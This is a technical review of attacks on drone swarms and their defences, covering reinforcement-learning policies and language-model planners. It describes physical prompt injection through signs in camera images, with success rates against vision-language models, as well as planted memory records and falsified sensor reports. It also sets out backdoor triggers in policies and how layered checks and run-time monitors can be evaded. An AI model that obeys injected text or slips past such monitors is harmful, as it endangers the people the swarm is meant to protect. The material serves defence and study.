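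Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, extended this to ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. One robot was hostile, and its controller had no access to the others' networks. It drew one honest robot away from the group, which none of four earlier attack methods managed. The failure was limited to one of the nine honest robots, and these were slow robots on a floor. But the hostile robot attacked only by moving, so checking signatures on messages would not have stopped it.

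### False observations

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones on two routes, each about 10 kilometres long, that cross and later merge. Once a second, each drone sped up, slowed down or held its speed, based on its own GPS position and the positions broadcast by up to five nearby drones. The simulated attack could falsify all of these positions at once, by up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction.

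A policy trained only on true positions had almost no near-collisions (two drones within 100 metres of each other) when up to about 25 per cent of observations were false. Above that level, near-collisions rose steeply, reaching about 18 per simulated run when 95 per cent were false.

An attack can also make drones less safe without making them worse at their task. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies trained under explicit safety limits. In one test, six agents jointly controlled a simulated robot hand. When the attack slightly altered the observations of three agents, one policy's safety cost, which adds up its violations, rose from 0 to 21.4, while its task reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. Random errors of the same size left the safety cost at zero.

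The attacker in that test had full access to the networks, and the test used a robot hand rather than a swarm. But the result shows that testing only with random noise, or monitoring only whether the task gets done, can miss a problem. In the flood search, the drones could finish every cell on time while passing dangerously close to one another, so the operator should record separation distances as well as cells searched.

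A coordination policy that withstands one kind of disturbance may fail under another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, six of them with simulated quadcopter swarms. They disturbed the agents' observations, actions or environment. Disturbances to observations and actions were either weak and applied to all agents or strong and applied to one. A policy that tolerated small errors in every agent's actions could still fail when one agent had bad observations. Policies that cooperated well without disturbances also tended to withstand mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.

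They also measured resilience, the ability to recover after a disturbance ends, by starting new runs from the disordered state it had left. A swarm might fly safely through jamming and then fail to regroup, and a test that ended with the jamming would miss that failure. Better training settings alone, without any special defence, raised robustness by an average of 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent across the four types of environment.

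### Training against an attacker

Robust training adds a simulated attacker. It looks for the policy that does best against the most harmful attack $\nu$ in a permitted set $\mathcal U$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\nu}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

This is a minimax problem, like the adversarial training of image detectors, but with reward in place of loss. Solving it exactly is impractical because every training step would require a search for the worst attack.

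Zongo and colleagues replace that search with a single calculation. Their critic estimates the future reward $V$ from observed quantities $s_1, s_2,\dots$, such as positions and speeds. If the attacker can change each quantity $s_i$ by at most $\kappa_i$, the worst combination of changes lowers the estimate by about

$$\sum_i \kappa_i\left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}\right|$$

For example, if $V$ falls by 0.01 for each metre of error to the east and 0.002 for each metre to the north, errors of 60 metres in both directions lower it by 0.72. The approximation is reliable for small errors, but 60 metres is not small compared with the near-collision limit of 100 metres, so the simulated attacker may not always have been the worst possible one.

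The resulting policy had almost no near-collisions until about 35 per cent of observations were false, and about five per run at 95 per cent. With true positions, it was as safe as the ordinary policy. One part of the training penalises the policy for acting differently on true and false observations, and another keeps it close to the ordinary policy when observations are true. Without the second part, near-collisions were common even without an attack. The published results cover separation but not delivery times, so it is unclear whether the added safety made flights slower.

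The bigger weakness is that each second's false observation in these simulations was independent of the last, so a position could jump by 60 metres and then back. An autopilot's own checks would reject many such jumps, so a real spoofer is more likely to move the position slowly in one direction. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink against such persistent attacks.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) shows how badly robust training can fail when a drone faces a different attack from the one it was trained against. In its simulations, one drone had to avoid moving obstacles under a kind of satellite spoofing that none of the policies had encountered in training. The best of the existing robust policies completed only 20 to 24 per cent of missions, fewer than an ordinary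 policy with no robust training, so robust training against the wrong attack had apparently made the drone perform worse.

The paper's own method completed 99 to 100 per cent. It starts from a robust policy and exposes it to gradually stronger false observations. At each stage, it keeps the pattern of the critic's prediction errors close to that of the previous stage, so the policy does not lose what it has learned. This is a strong result for one drone in one simulator. The test did not include a swarm, where one drone's false position also affects its neighbours.

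Training can also prepare drones for a hostile partner. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), each agent estimates from its observations which partner is hostile and acts accordingly. Across a range of disturbances in three games, the method earned 6 to 25 per cent more reward than the alternatives. It assumes a single attacker that stays the same throughout a run. Li, Mao and colleagues note that policies trained this way remain vulnerable to false observations, another case in which robustness to one kind of attack doesn't protect against a different kind.

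### Voting over subsets of messages

A different defence assumes only that the number of false messages is limited, and allows them to contain anything. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, train a policy to act on a few randomly chosen messages at a time. In flight, the drone runs this policy on every possible subset of that size from the messages it receives. It then takes the action chosen most often, or the median if the action is a continuous quantity such as a speed.

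Each of the ten drones over the flood receives nine messages. Suppose two are false. Of the $\binom 9k$ subsets of $k$ messages, $\binom 7k$ contain no false message. For pairs, that is 21 of 36.

| Messages in each subset | All subsets | Clean subsets | Votes needed to guarantee a listed action | Guarantee for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 50 | No |

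When each vote is based on a pair of messages, false messages can affect at most 15 votes, so an action with 16 votes must have the support of at least one pair of honest messages. This guarantees that the drone takes an action the policy would also have chosen from honest messages alone. The drone can check whether the guarantee applies at every step by counting the votes.

More than half the subsets must be clean to guarantee that the median lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets produce. Subsets of three fail this condition because only 35 of 84 are clean. Sun and colleagues use the largest subsets that satisfy it, in this case pairs, because larger subsets give the policy more information and improve its performance in ordinary conditions. With a third false message, only 15 of the 36 pairs would be clean, and the drone would have to fall back on single messages.

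An action can satisfy either guarantee and still be unsafe. For example, if a drone can pass a church tower on either side, 10 clean pairs might output a sideways speed of 2 metres per second to the left and 11 the same speed to the right. If the attacker makes the other 15 pairs output zero, the median is zero and the drone flies into the tower. The guarantee still holds, because zero lies between the two clean outputs. If the drone instead chose between "left", "right" and "straight on", "straight on" would win with 15 votes, one short of 16, so the drone could detect the doubtful result and slow down. A short list of actions is therefore the safer design for steering around obstacles.

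The defence covers only messages. The drone's own observations go into every subset, so a spoofed receiver would affect all 36 answers. The defence also needs enough neighbours. If a drone hears only five others and two send false messages, just three of the ten possible pairs are clean, and the drone must use single messages instead. The computing load is moderate, at 180 runs of the network a second (36 runs, five times a second). A drone can reduce this load by sampling fewer subsets, but this weakens the guarantee.

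Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated agents collecting food and ten managing stock, not on drones. Agents using it earned about as much reward with one or two false messages as with none. Agents without a defence lost much of their reward, and under the strongest attacks they sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages. Adversarial training did not help, because it could not prepare the agents for messages that might contain anything.

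### Poisoned training and hidden triggers

Crude poisoning makes the policy perform badly, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find, because the policy works normally until the hidden trigger appears.

A trigger for a policy can be a sequence of events, whereas one in a camera image might be a printed symbol. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reviews attacks in which the trigger is a series of observations or another agent's movements. *BLAST* (2025) reports that a trigger hidden in a single agent can make a whole cooperative team fail, while the team performs almost normally the rest of the time. The damage spreads because the drones rely on one another, so every drone's policy must be checked.

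Some of these attacks alter the reward calculation instead of the recorded data, so a developer has to protect the simulator and the reward code as carefully as the training flights. Testing is a weak defence because no number of ordinary flights will reveal the attack if none of them contains the trigger.

### Learning across several drones

In federated learning, drones or swarms train a shared model without sending their recordings to a central computer. Gharami and Moni use the standard method, federated averaging, for their intrusion detector. In each round, some of the swarms train the model on their own data, and a server averages the changes they send back and distributes the result. Training this way saves radio time and keeps images of flood victims on the drones, but the developer never sees the data behind an update.

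Plain averaging gives a single participant a lot of power. Suppose nine drones each want to raise one of the model's weights by about 0.02, and drone 4 sends a change of $-2$. The average is

$$\frac{9\times0.02-2}{10}\approx-0.18$$

so the weight moves the wrong way, by nine times as much. Robust aggregation limits such updates, for example by taking the median, which here stays at about 0.02. It has the same drawback as trimming extreme positions. The one drone that has filmed people wading through muddy water may honestly send an unusual update, and the median will largely ignore it. A hidden trigger, meanwhile, may not require an update that looks unusual.

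The most relevant test is in *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025), which simulated drones that sent both poisoned updates and false positions. The proposed system kept collision rates at or below 6 per cent, compared with more than 40 per cent with plain averaging, but even 6 per cent is far too high for flights over people. The system combines robust aggregation with a layered structure that confines a bad update to one region, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

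*Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) studied five drone service providers, two of which sent malicious updates. Its screening method, which adjusts its limits during training, consistently identified the right number of honest providers. Methods without screening treated all five as honest.

Other designs change which drones take part. *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026), a survey, describes one scheme that accepts updates only from drones that meet conditions on trust and relevance. Another groups the drones into clusters to contain the effect of a compromised one, and records every update in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The log lets the developer find out later which drone sent a bad update, but it does not stop the update.

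A swarm may also have no central server. *TASER* (2026), a proposal for suppressing hidden triggers, covers swarms in which each drone exchanges updates only with its immediate neighbours and has to compress them to save bandwidth. No single computer sees all the updates, so a malicious one is harder to spot by comparing it with the others. For ten drones that return to the same base every day, it is simpler to train on the ground between flights, where somebody can inspect the data.

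### Releasing and withdrawing a model

Recording where data came from, signing files, releasing new versions in stages and being able to roll them back are standard practice for ordinary software. Swarm developers can adopt these practices without waiting for drone experiments.

The record for each training flight should list which drone made it, when, with which software, and who labelled the images. It should also include a hash of the files, so that later changes can be detected. If the operator discovers in June that drone 4 was compromised in April, the developer can remove everything that drone has recorded since April and retrain. The record doesn't prove that the data are true, since an image of a dummy placed on a roof to fool the drone would be misleading even if its record were accurate.

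Similarly, signing a model file doesn't protect against poisoned training, because the developer will have signed the poisoned model. The signature should also cover the version number, and the drones should refuse older versions, so that an attacker can't reinstall a genuine model with a known weakness.

Staged release means trying a new model on a small scale before installing it everywhere. It catches frequent faults much better than rare ones. If each flight independently has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a fault, 20 trial flights have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 299 flights.

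The developer can update a person detector on one of the ten drones first and compare that drone's sightings with the others', but should update a coordination policy on a whole swarm at once, beginning with a swarm that flies over empty ground. If one drone runs the new policy and nine run the old one, each version flies with partners it did not train with, which caused so many collisions in the AT-Drone tests.

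In a rollback to an earlier model, all ten drones should switch together, preferably on the ground. They need a new signed authorisation, because they otherwise refuse old versions. In flight, a hand-written flocking rule is a better fallback than an older network that may share the fault. The developer must also remove the suspect data before training again, or the next model is likely to have the same fault.

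## Checking the information a language model plans from

A language-model planner works from a prompt, a text that ordinary software assembles before each decision. For the ten drones over the flood, the prompt might contain the operator's orders, every drone's position and battery level, recent sightings, camera images and a record of past decisions. The model has no other information about the flood, so an attacker who changes any of these items can redirect the swarm without tampering with the model or the aircraft.

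### How the prompt comes together

*LLM-Enabled In-Context Learning for Data Collection Scheduling in UAV-Assisted Sensor Networks* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for one drone that collects data from sensors on the ground. The prompt gives the goal, the rules, some worked examples and each sensor's current state, and the model chooses which sensor the drone visits next. The software then adds the decision and the resulting data loss to the next prompt, so the model can adapt without retraining. This planner lost about 56 per cent less data than a rule that chose sensors by the strength of their radio links. But the model also learned from a misleading example that an attacker had inserted, and sent the drone to sensors with poor links.

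Newer planners control more of the flight. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), the user states a mission in ordinary language, and the model runs the swarm from take-off to completion by retrieving live drone data and calling functions. A second agent monitors the flight and adds reminders to the prompt when something looks unsafe. The model may not follow these reminders, because they are only text in its prompt.

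The planner is open to prompt injection because it receives orders and data in the same input. A heading such as "sensor data" may help the model tell a reading from an order, but it does not force the model to treat them differently.

Images add another route. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a vision-language model's output $y$ as

$$y=f_l\bigl(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\bigr)$$

where $f_v$ converts the image $I$ into numbers, $f_t$ does the same for the written prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ combines them. Words on a roof therefore reach the language model alongside the operator's words. A filter that reads only the written prompt will miss them, as *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) points out.

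Text in an image can also make a model misidentify what the image shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes how a handwritten label made a well-known image model classify an object as the thing named on the label. It also cites a test of 99 vision-language models, which lost 26 per cent of their accuracy on average when the images contained misleading text.

A false label or a false battery reading contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would let both through. The planner needs protection against false information as well as text that gives instructions.

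### CHAI

Burbano and colleagues tested whether signs could change the decisions of two vision-language models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B. In the landing test, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker wanted it to choose the crowded one. In the aerial tracking test, the model had to decide whether a car seen from a drone was a particular police car. Both tests used simulated images. In the third test, a robotic ground vehicle faced an obstacle, and the attacker wanted the model to order it forward. For this test, the team printed the signs and photographed them with the vehicle's camera.

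The table shows the percentage of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. "New images" are ones the team did not use to design the sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 72.8 | 15.5 | 66.4 |
| Drone landing, new images | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Aerial tracking | 0 | 92.0 | 14.5 | 92.5 |
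| Aerial tracking, new images | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5 per cent for aerial tracking, but the averages in the paper's results are 92.0 and 92.5 per cent. The figure of at least 87 per cent for the real vehicle applies only to GPT-4o. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so some of its apparent failures under attack may be ordinary mistakes.

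On the real vehicle, GPT-4o's output mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. An operator therefore can't assume that a planner will avoid a hazard mentioned in its output.

The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. Signs with well-chosen words in plain colours fooled GPT-4o in 25.5 per cent of landing images and 86.5 per cent of tracking images, while signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours fooled it in 6.3 per cent and zero per cent. The attack also worked in several languages and in simulated rain.

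The team then put the landing test into a flight simulator, where each decision moved the drone. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the sign was present it flew to the roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs. All the runs used the same two roofs and the same initial flight path, so the result shows that the attack is repeatable in one scene but does not measure how often it would work across a town.

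The attacker also had considerable advantages. They knew the task and prompt, could query the model while designing the sign, and could place it where the camera would see it. The team collected only a little over a hundred images for all its tests and did not fly a real drone.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much more capable. However, *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 language models in 41,824 attacks on software agents and found that more capable models were not automatically harder to mislead. Those agents did office and computer tasks, so the study does not show how often a current model would land a drone on the wrong roof.

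### Defences against misleading text in images

Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring a signature on every instruction works only where the system knows in advance who may give instructions. People stranded by a flood have no keys to sign with, but the swarm still needs to read a message they paint on a roof. Burbano and colleagues did not test a defence.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested three simple defences against printed notes meant to change a robot's plan. The models tested used photographs of a table to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables. Across 5,670 trials without a defence, attacks succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent against Qwen3-VL-32B. The models differed in how often they mentioned the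 note and in how often they followed it after mentioning it.

The first defence was an instruction to the model to ignore instructions in the scene. The second used a separate call to the same model to check whether the plan followed the original command. The third masked text before the model saw the image. All three substantially reduced the attacks, though results varied by model, and none harmed general performance on the sorting task. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences may harm tasks that require reading labels. In the flood search, masking could hide a call for help, so the software should send the original image to the operator whenever it masks text for the planner. The second defence may also repeat the planner's mistake, because the same model sees the same image.

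Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, found that changing how misleading text looks does little to improve a model's accuracy. They tested two models on 600 questions about images. The models answered 57 per cent correctly with the text present and 89 per cent without it. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its appearance in other ways raised accuracy to 65 per cent, while removing it or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 87 per cent.

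The QuISE defence first finds text in the image that might affect the answer. It then makes two copies of the image and replaces the text in each with different words unrelated to the question or the scene. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it returns the model's answer for the original image. Across four models, QuISE corrected 67.9 to 75.0 per cent of the errors that attacks had caused, and made wrong 0.5 to 1.1 per cent of the answers that had been right despite the attack.

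Returning to the answer from the original image suits general questions because the text in the image may be necessary, as when someone asks what a sign says. It is unsafe for choosing a landing place, because the original image may contain the attacker's text. If the answers from the original and edited images disagree, the drone should look again or ask the operator. QuISE also needs at least five model calls to edit an image and compare the answers. At the median speeds Ramos Silva and Burke measured for language models controlling drones, five successive calls would take about 3 to 15 seconds.

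Another approach records where each piece of information came from. In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), the operator signs the mission, and software outside the model labels later information with its source, such as a camera, a microphone or the model's memory. Each part of the mission has a list of sources that may change it. For example, a camera can report an obstacle, but text in its images cannot change the destination. In 240 trials, two language models followed an injected change 109 times, and the software rejected all 109 resulting actions. These tests were preliminary and did not use a robot or a simulator.

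Source labels would not necessarily stop the landing attack in CHAI, because a label shows that information came from the camera but not whether it is true. The operator had authorised the drone to choose a safe roof from its camera images, so either roof was within the mission. The sign only had to change the model's judgement of which roof was safe.

Strict separation between instructions and data can also stop a system from doing its job. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compared defences for software agents on three groups of tasks. Without a defence, 13 to 23 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the group, and the agents completed 92 to 97 per cent of tasks when there was no attack. With CaMeL, which prevents untrusted data from determining which actions the agent takes, only 0.6 to 2.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 6 to 23 per cent of tasks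 when there was no attack. With a much simpler method, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, 6 to 16 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 96 to 99 per cent of tasks.

Developers can also train models against these attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training a model to finish its task while ignoring misleading text or images that an automated attacker inserts. Finishing the task matters for drones too, because a few signs could halt the rescue if the planner stopped searching whenever it saw suspicious text.

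### False reports that contain no instructions

An attacker can mislead a planning model by altering the numbers in a report, without getting the model to mistake data for an instruction. *LLM-Centric Agentic AI for UAV Swarms* (Emami, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planning system called LAUS and describes a priority manipulation attack against it, which makes urgent jobs look unimportant and vice versa. The planner still follows its orders correctly, but it bases its plans on false reports.

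Homaei and colleagues tested this attack in October 2026 on a simulated swarm. Three drones collected data packets from twenty ground sensors in a square 100 metres wide. The mission had 30 rounds of five seconds, and in each round a language model assigned every drone to a sensor. Each sensor reported its backlog of packets, its remaining energy and its path loss, which is how much its radio signal weakens on the way to a drone.

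A sensor could store 60 packets, and a successful visit removed up to 24. Each sensor received an average of 2.6 new packets per round, and never more than four. A mission's score was the number of packets lost because a sensor was full plus the number of failed transmissions, so lower scores were better.

The attacker multiplied or divided the reported numbers by three. A sensor with 45 waiting packets could then appear to have 15, and one with 15 could appear to have 45. Both numbers are possible, so checking the report's format would not reveal the attack.

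The original LAUS work reported that the attack raised the cost to 14.2 times its normal value. Homaei and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, measured a 3.13-fold increase with their own language model. When they replaced the model with a hand-written scheduler that read the same reports, they measured a 13.8-fold increase. They conclude that the larger figure comes from a scheduler that follows the reports more greedily, not from a stronger attack. Vulnerability to false data therefore has to be measured separately for each planner.

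### Five layers of checks

The defence has five layers. As described earlier, the team tested each check against an attacker who could already defeat the previous ones.

| Layer | What it does | Attacker it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the report's authentication tag and whether its values are physically possible | Controls the software that writes and signs reports |
| 2 | Compares path loss with the known positions of drones and sensors, and energy with past visits | Changes only the backlogs |
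| 3 | Compares changes in backlog with the packets collected | Keeps every change within the limits of layers 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Changes a schedule that neglects some sensors | Does damage with a schedule that looks acceptable |
| 5 | Records decisions and switches to a simple scheduler after repeated rejections | Causes too few rejections to trigger the switch |

The tag in layer 1 covers a counter as well as the data, so an attacker can't resend an old report. The limits on physical values are less effective. They reject a path loss too low for any sensor in the area, but they can't reject a backlog of zero, because a sensor may have no data waiting. An attacker with the signing key can therefore make a sensor with a large backlog appear to have none.

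Layer 2 checks each report against outside information. It calculates the expected path loss from the drones' planned routes and the sensors' positions, and rejects a report that differs by more than about 1.9 decibels. Ordinary measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 decibels. The layer also checks energy each round and adds up the discrepancies over five rounds, because an attacker could otherwise introduce a large error in small steps, as in a slow satellite-spoofing attack.

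### The queue check

Layer 3 uses the arrivals formula given earlier, which is the new backlog minus the old backlog plus the packets collected. Suppose a sensor has 36 packets. A drone collects 24 and three new ones arrive, leaving 15. The table shows what the formula gives for true reports and for reports inflated by a factor of 1.5.

| Reports | Old backlog | Packets collected | New backlog | Implied arrivals |
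|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 36 | 24 | 15 | 3 |
| Both inflated 1.5 times | 54 | 24 | 22.5 | -7.5 |
| Only the new one inflated | 36 | 24 | 22.5 | 10.5 |

A negative number of packets cannot arrive, so the second pair of reports must be false. Rounding 22.5 up or down would not remove the contradiction. In the third row, the attack begins between the two reports. These reports imply 10.5 arrivals, which is also impossible because at most four packets can arrive in a round.

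In general, if the attacker multiplies both backlogs by $\kappa$, a drone collects $c$ packets and $a$ packets really arrive, the formula gives

$$\hat a=\kappa a-(\kappa-1)c$$

The inflated backlog should fall by $\kappa c$ when a drone collects $c$ packets, but the drone's own receipts account for only $c$. The implied number of arrivals stays at zero or above only if

$$\kappa\le\frac{c}{c-a}$$

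When a drone collects 24 packets and there are at most four arrivals, the largest possible value is $24/20=1.2$. An attacker who inflates the reports by more than that will be caught the first time a drone collects a full load from the sensor.

The check is weaker when no drone visits the sensor. If an unvisited sensor always reports half its true backlog, three arrivals appear as 1.5, which is within the permitted range. The low figure also makes the planner less likely to send a drone, whose visit would reveal the discrepancy. Layer 4 helps by reassigning a drone, if one is within reach, to any sensor that has gone more than 18 rounds without a visit.

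The check also requires an accurate limit on arrivals. If the operator didn't know the real maximum and set the limit at ten instead of four, an attacker could inflate an unvisited sensor's backlog 2.5 times without exceeding the limit.

Fewer quantities in a flood search follow such a simple rule. Packets leave a sensor only when a drone collects them or the sensor's memory overflows, but people can climb onto a roof or leave by boat between two flights. A change in the number of sightings therefore doesn't prove that a report is false. Battery charge and distance flown are easier to check, because a drone cannot gain charge in the air or cross the town in a second.

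### When detection increased the losses

Homaei and colleagues ran each combination of attack and defence 30 times. The last column below shows how often all three drones followed the exact assignment the attacker wanted.

| Attacker | Active layers | Average cost | Relative to no attack | Attacker's assignment followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.93 | 1.00 | Not applicable |
| None | All five | 41.00 | 1.03 | Not applicable |
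| Changes reports in transit | None | 124.97 | 3.13 | 6.6% |
| Changes reports in transit | 1 | 223.97 | 5.61 | 0.1% |
| Changes reports in transit | 1 and 5 | 89.37 | 2.24 | 0.2% |
| Changes reports in transit | 4 | 93.10 | 2.33 | 6.9% |
| Changes reports in transit | 1 and 4 | 165.50 | 4.14 | 0.0% |
| Controls the reporting software | 1 | 126.37 | 3.16 | 7.0% |
| Controls the reporting software | 1 and 2 | 220.07 | 5.51 | 0.2% |
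| Controls the reporting software | All five | 89.63 | 2.24 | 0.2% |
| Changes only backlogs | All five | 40.87 | 1.02 | 0.1% |
| Stays within the limits of the checks | All five | 43.23 | 1.08 | 0.1% |

When an attacker changed reports in transit, the authentication check detected every false report and almost eliminated the attacker's control of the schedule. But the cost rose from 124.97 with no defence to 223.97, an increase of 79 per cent. Layer 2 had a similar effect on the attacker who controlled the reporting software.

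The increase occurred because the system replaced rejected values with those from the last accepted report. The attack continued in every round, so the system never accepted a new report, and the planner kept using sensor data from the start of the mission. It could send drones back to sensors they had just emptied while others filled up. The false reports had at least changed as the real backlogs changed.

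A single neglected sensor can lose nearly as many packets as the whole swarm loses in a normal mission. If it starts with 21 packets and receives 2.6 per round, it reaches its limit of 60 after 15 rounds and loses about 39 packets in the remaining 15 rounds.

The old data also interfered with detection. Layer 2 rejected every report from the compromised software, but only about one in fifteen rejections was due to tampering in that round. The rest occurred because the system compared new reports with data it had already replaced. A high rejection rate was therefore poor evidence of how much tampering was still going on.

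Layer 5 reduced the loss by switching to a simple scheduler that uses neither the language model nor the current report. This scheduler sends drones to sensors within reach, giving priority to those that have waited a long time and had a large backlog when the system last accepted a figure. The drones have a record of when they last visited each sensor, so the schedule keeps changing even when the backlog figures are old. The system switches when it has rejected reports or schedules in more than three of the last five rounds. Under continuous attack, the simple scheduler was in control for about 93 per cent of the mission.

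Layer 4, by contrast, detected no false reports, and the attacker's assignment went through as often as before. But the layer removed 37.5 per cent of the extra cost by making sure that no sensor waited too long. Counting only detections would make layer 4 look useless and layer 1 nearly perfect.

The same problem could arise in the flood search. Suppose a full charge lasts 25 minutes and the last accepted report from drone 4 put its battery at 80 per cent. Ten minutes later the battery is at 40 per cent, but a planner using the old report may send the drone too far to return. The prompt should give the age of each reading, and the software should stop using a reading once it is too old for the decision.

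A forecast may be better than an old value. For the sensor in the queue example, the software could subtract the 24 packets collected from the old backlog of 36 and add the average of 2.6 arrivals. The result, 14.6, is close to the true backlog of 15. Errors would accumulate over a long attack, so the system would still need a fallback. Homaei and colleagues suggest replacing a rejected path loss with the value calculated from positions, but they tested only the rule that reuses old data. That rule was harmful, but their results don't show whether other responses to a detected attack would be.

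### How far the results apply

All these results come from simulations using a compressed version of one small language model, Qwen3-8B. The model reached its limit on reasoning length in every decision, and a different limit would have produced different schedules. A larger model might detect that a report was old, or it might follow false figures more closely, as the hand-written scheduler did.

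The small area made some checks stricter. In a square 2 kilometres wide, path loss could vary much more, so layer 1 would accept larger changes. Layer 2 would also be less exact if buildings or weather made the real path loss differ from the calculated one. The checks take about an eighth of a millisecond per five-second round, so computing time should not prevent their use on a larger swarm.

The attacker who changed only backlogs reduced the changes until they would pass the checks, which left them too small to do damage. The test confirms the calculated limits but does not show what would happen if the operator had set them wrongly.

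The attacker who stayed within all the checks used a copy of the planner to find the most harmful of eight possible reports in each round. The average cost was 8 per cent above normal, but two of the 30 missions lost 47 and 57 more packets than under a simpler version of the attack. Layer 4 made no changes in either mission because the schedules stayed within its limits. An operator flying drones over a flood would care more about those two missions than about the average.

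When an attacker inserted an invented record into the planner's memory, every layer that checks incoming reports also failed to detect it. The drones followed the attacker's assignment in 1.6 per cent of rounds, although the cost did not rise. The planner's memory therefore needs its own protection, such as signed records that the software checks before adding them to the prompt.

It is also unclear whether this task needed a language model. In separate runs without an attack, the hand-written scheduler lost 34.4 packets, compared with 39.93 for the language model in the main tests. The simple scheduler in layer 5 never ran a whole mission on true reports, so its normal performance is unknown. An operator considering a language-model planner should first compare it with the simple scheduler on true reports.

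## Limiting what AI components can make a drone do

Checks on a planner's inputs will miss some false reports, and a model can also make a bad decision from true ones. Run-time assurance limits the damage by using a simple trusted monitor, which watches the drone and restricts or replaces the output of a component that nobody can fully verify.

Fighter aircraft already use this method to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, the jet's automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue because the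 system worked the same way regardless of who or what was flying. The same monitor could therefore protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

### Monitor, switch and recovery

| Part | Job | Example over the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | Does the useful work, with no safety guarantee | The planner sends drone 4 to a new cell |
| Monitor | Checks whether the drone can still stay within its limits | It predicts that drone 4 will leave the search area |
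| Switch | Selects the command that reaches the autopilot | It blocks the planner's command |
| Recovery behaviour | Keeps the drone safe with simple, tested software | Drone 4 brakes, hovers and returns to its last permitted cell |

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a new controller with a simple one that takes over whenever a monitor flags the new one as unsafe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its designers wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems ran. A drone can recover without landing. When the defence of Homaei and colleagues rejected the language model's schedule as untrustworthy, a simple scheduler took over and the mission continued.

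The developer can retrain the AI component without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor's guarantee does not depend on how the AI works. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers who use run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. If a planner triggers the recovery every minute during a search for survivors, the drone may be safe, but the interruptions will keep it from finding many people.

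The aviation standard for this approach is ASTM F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft of that edition, which several of them helped to write. The draft adds an input manager, which checks data from unassured sources before the monitor may use them.

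The standard's most useful idea for a swarm is coverage, which means that every situation in which the AI component may operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery action that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid the AI to operate in that situation. For example, suppose the only battery monitor runs at the ground station, and the planner may send drones behind a hill where they lose contact with it. The operator must either put a battery monitor on each drone or forbid the planner to send drones there.

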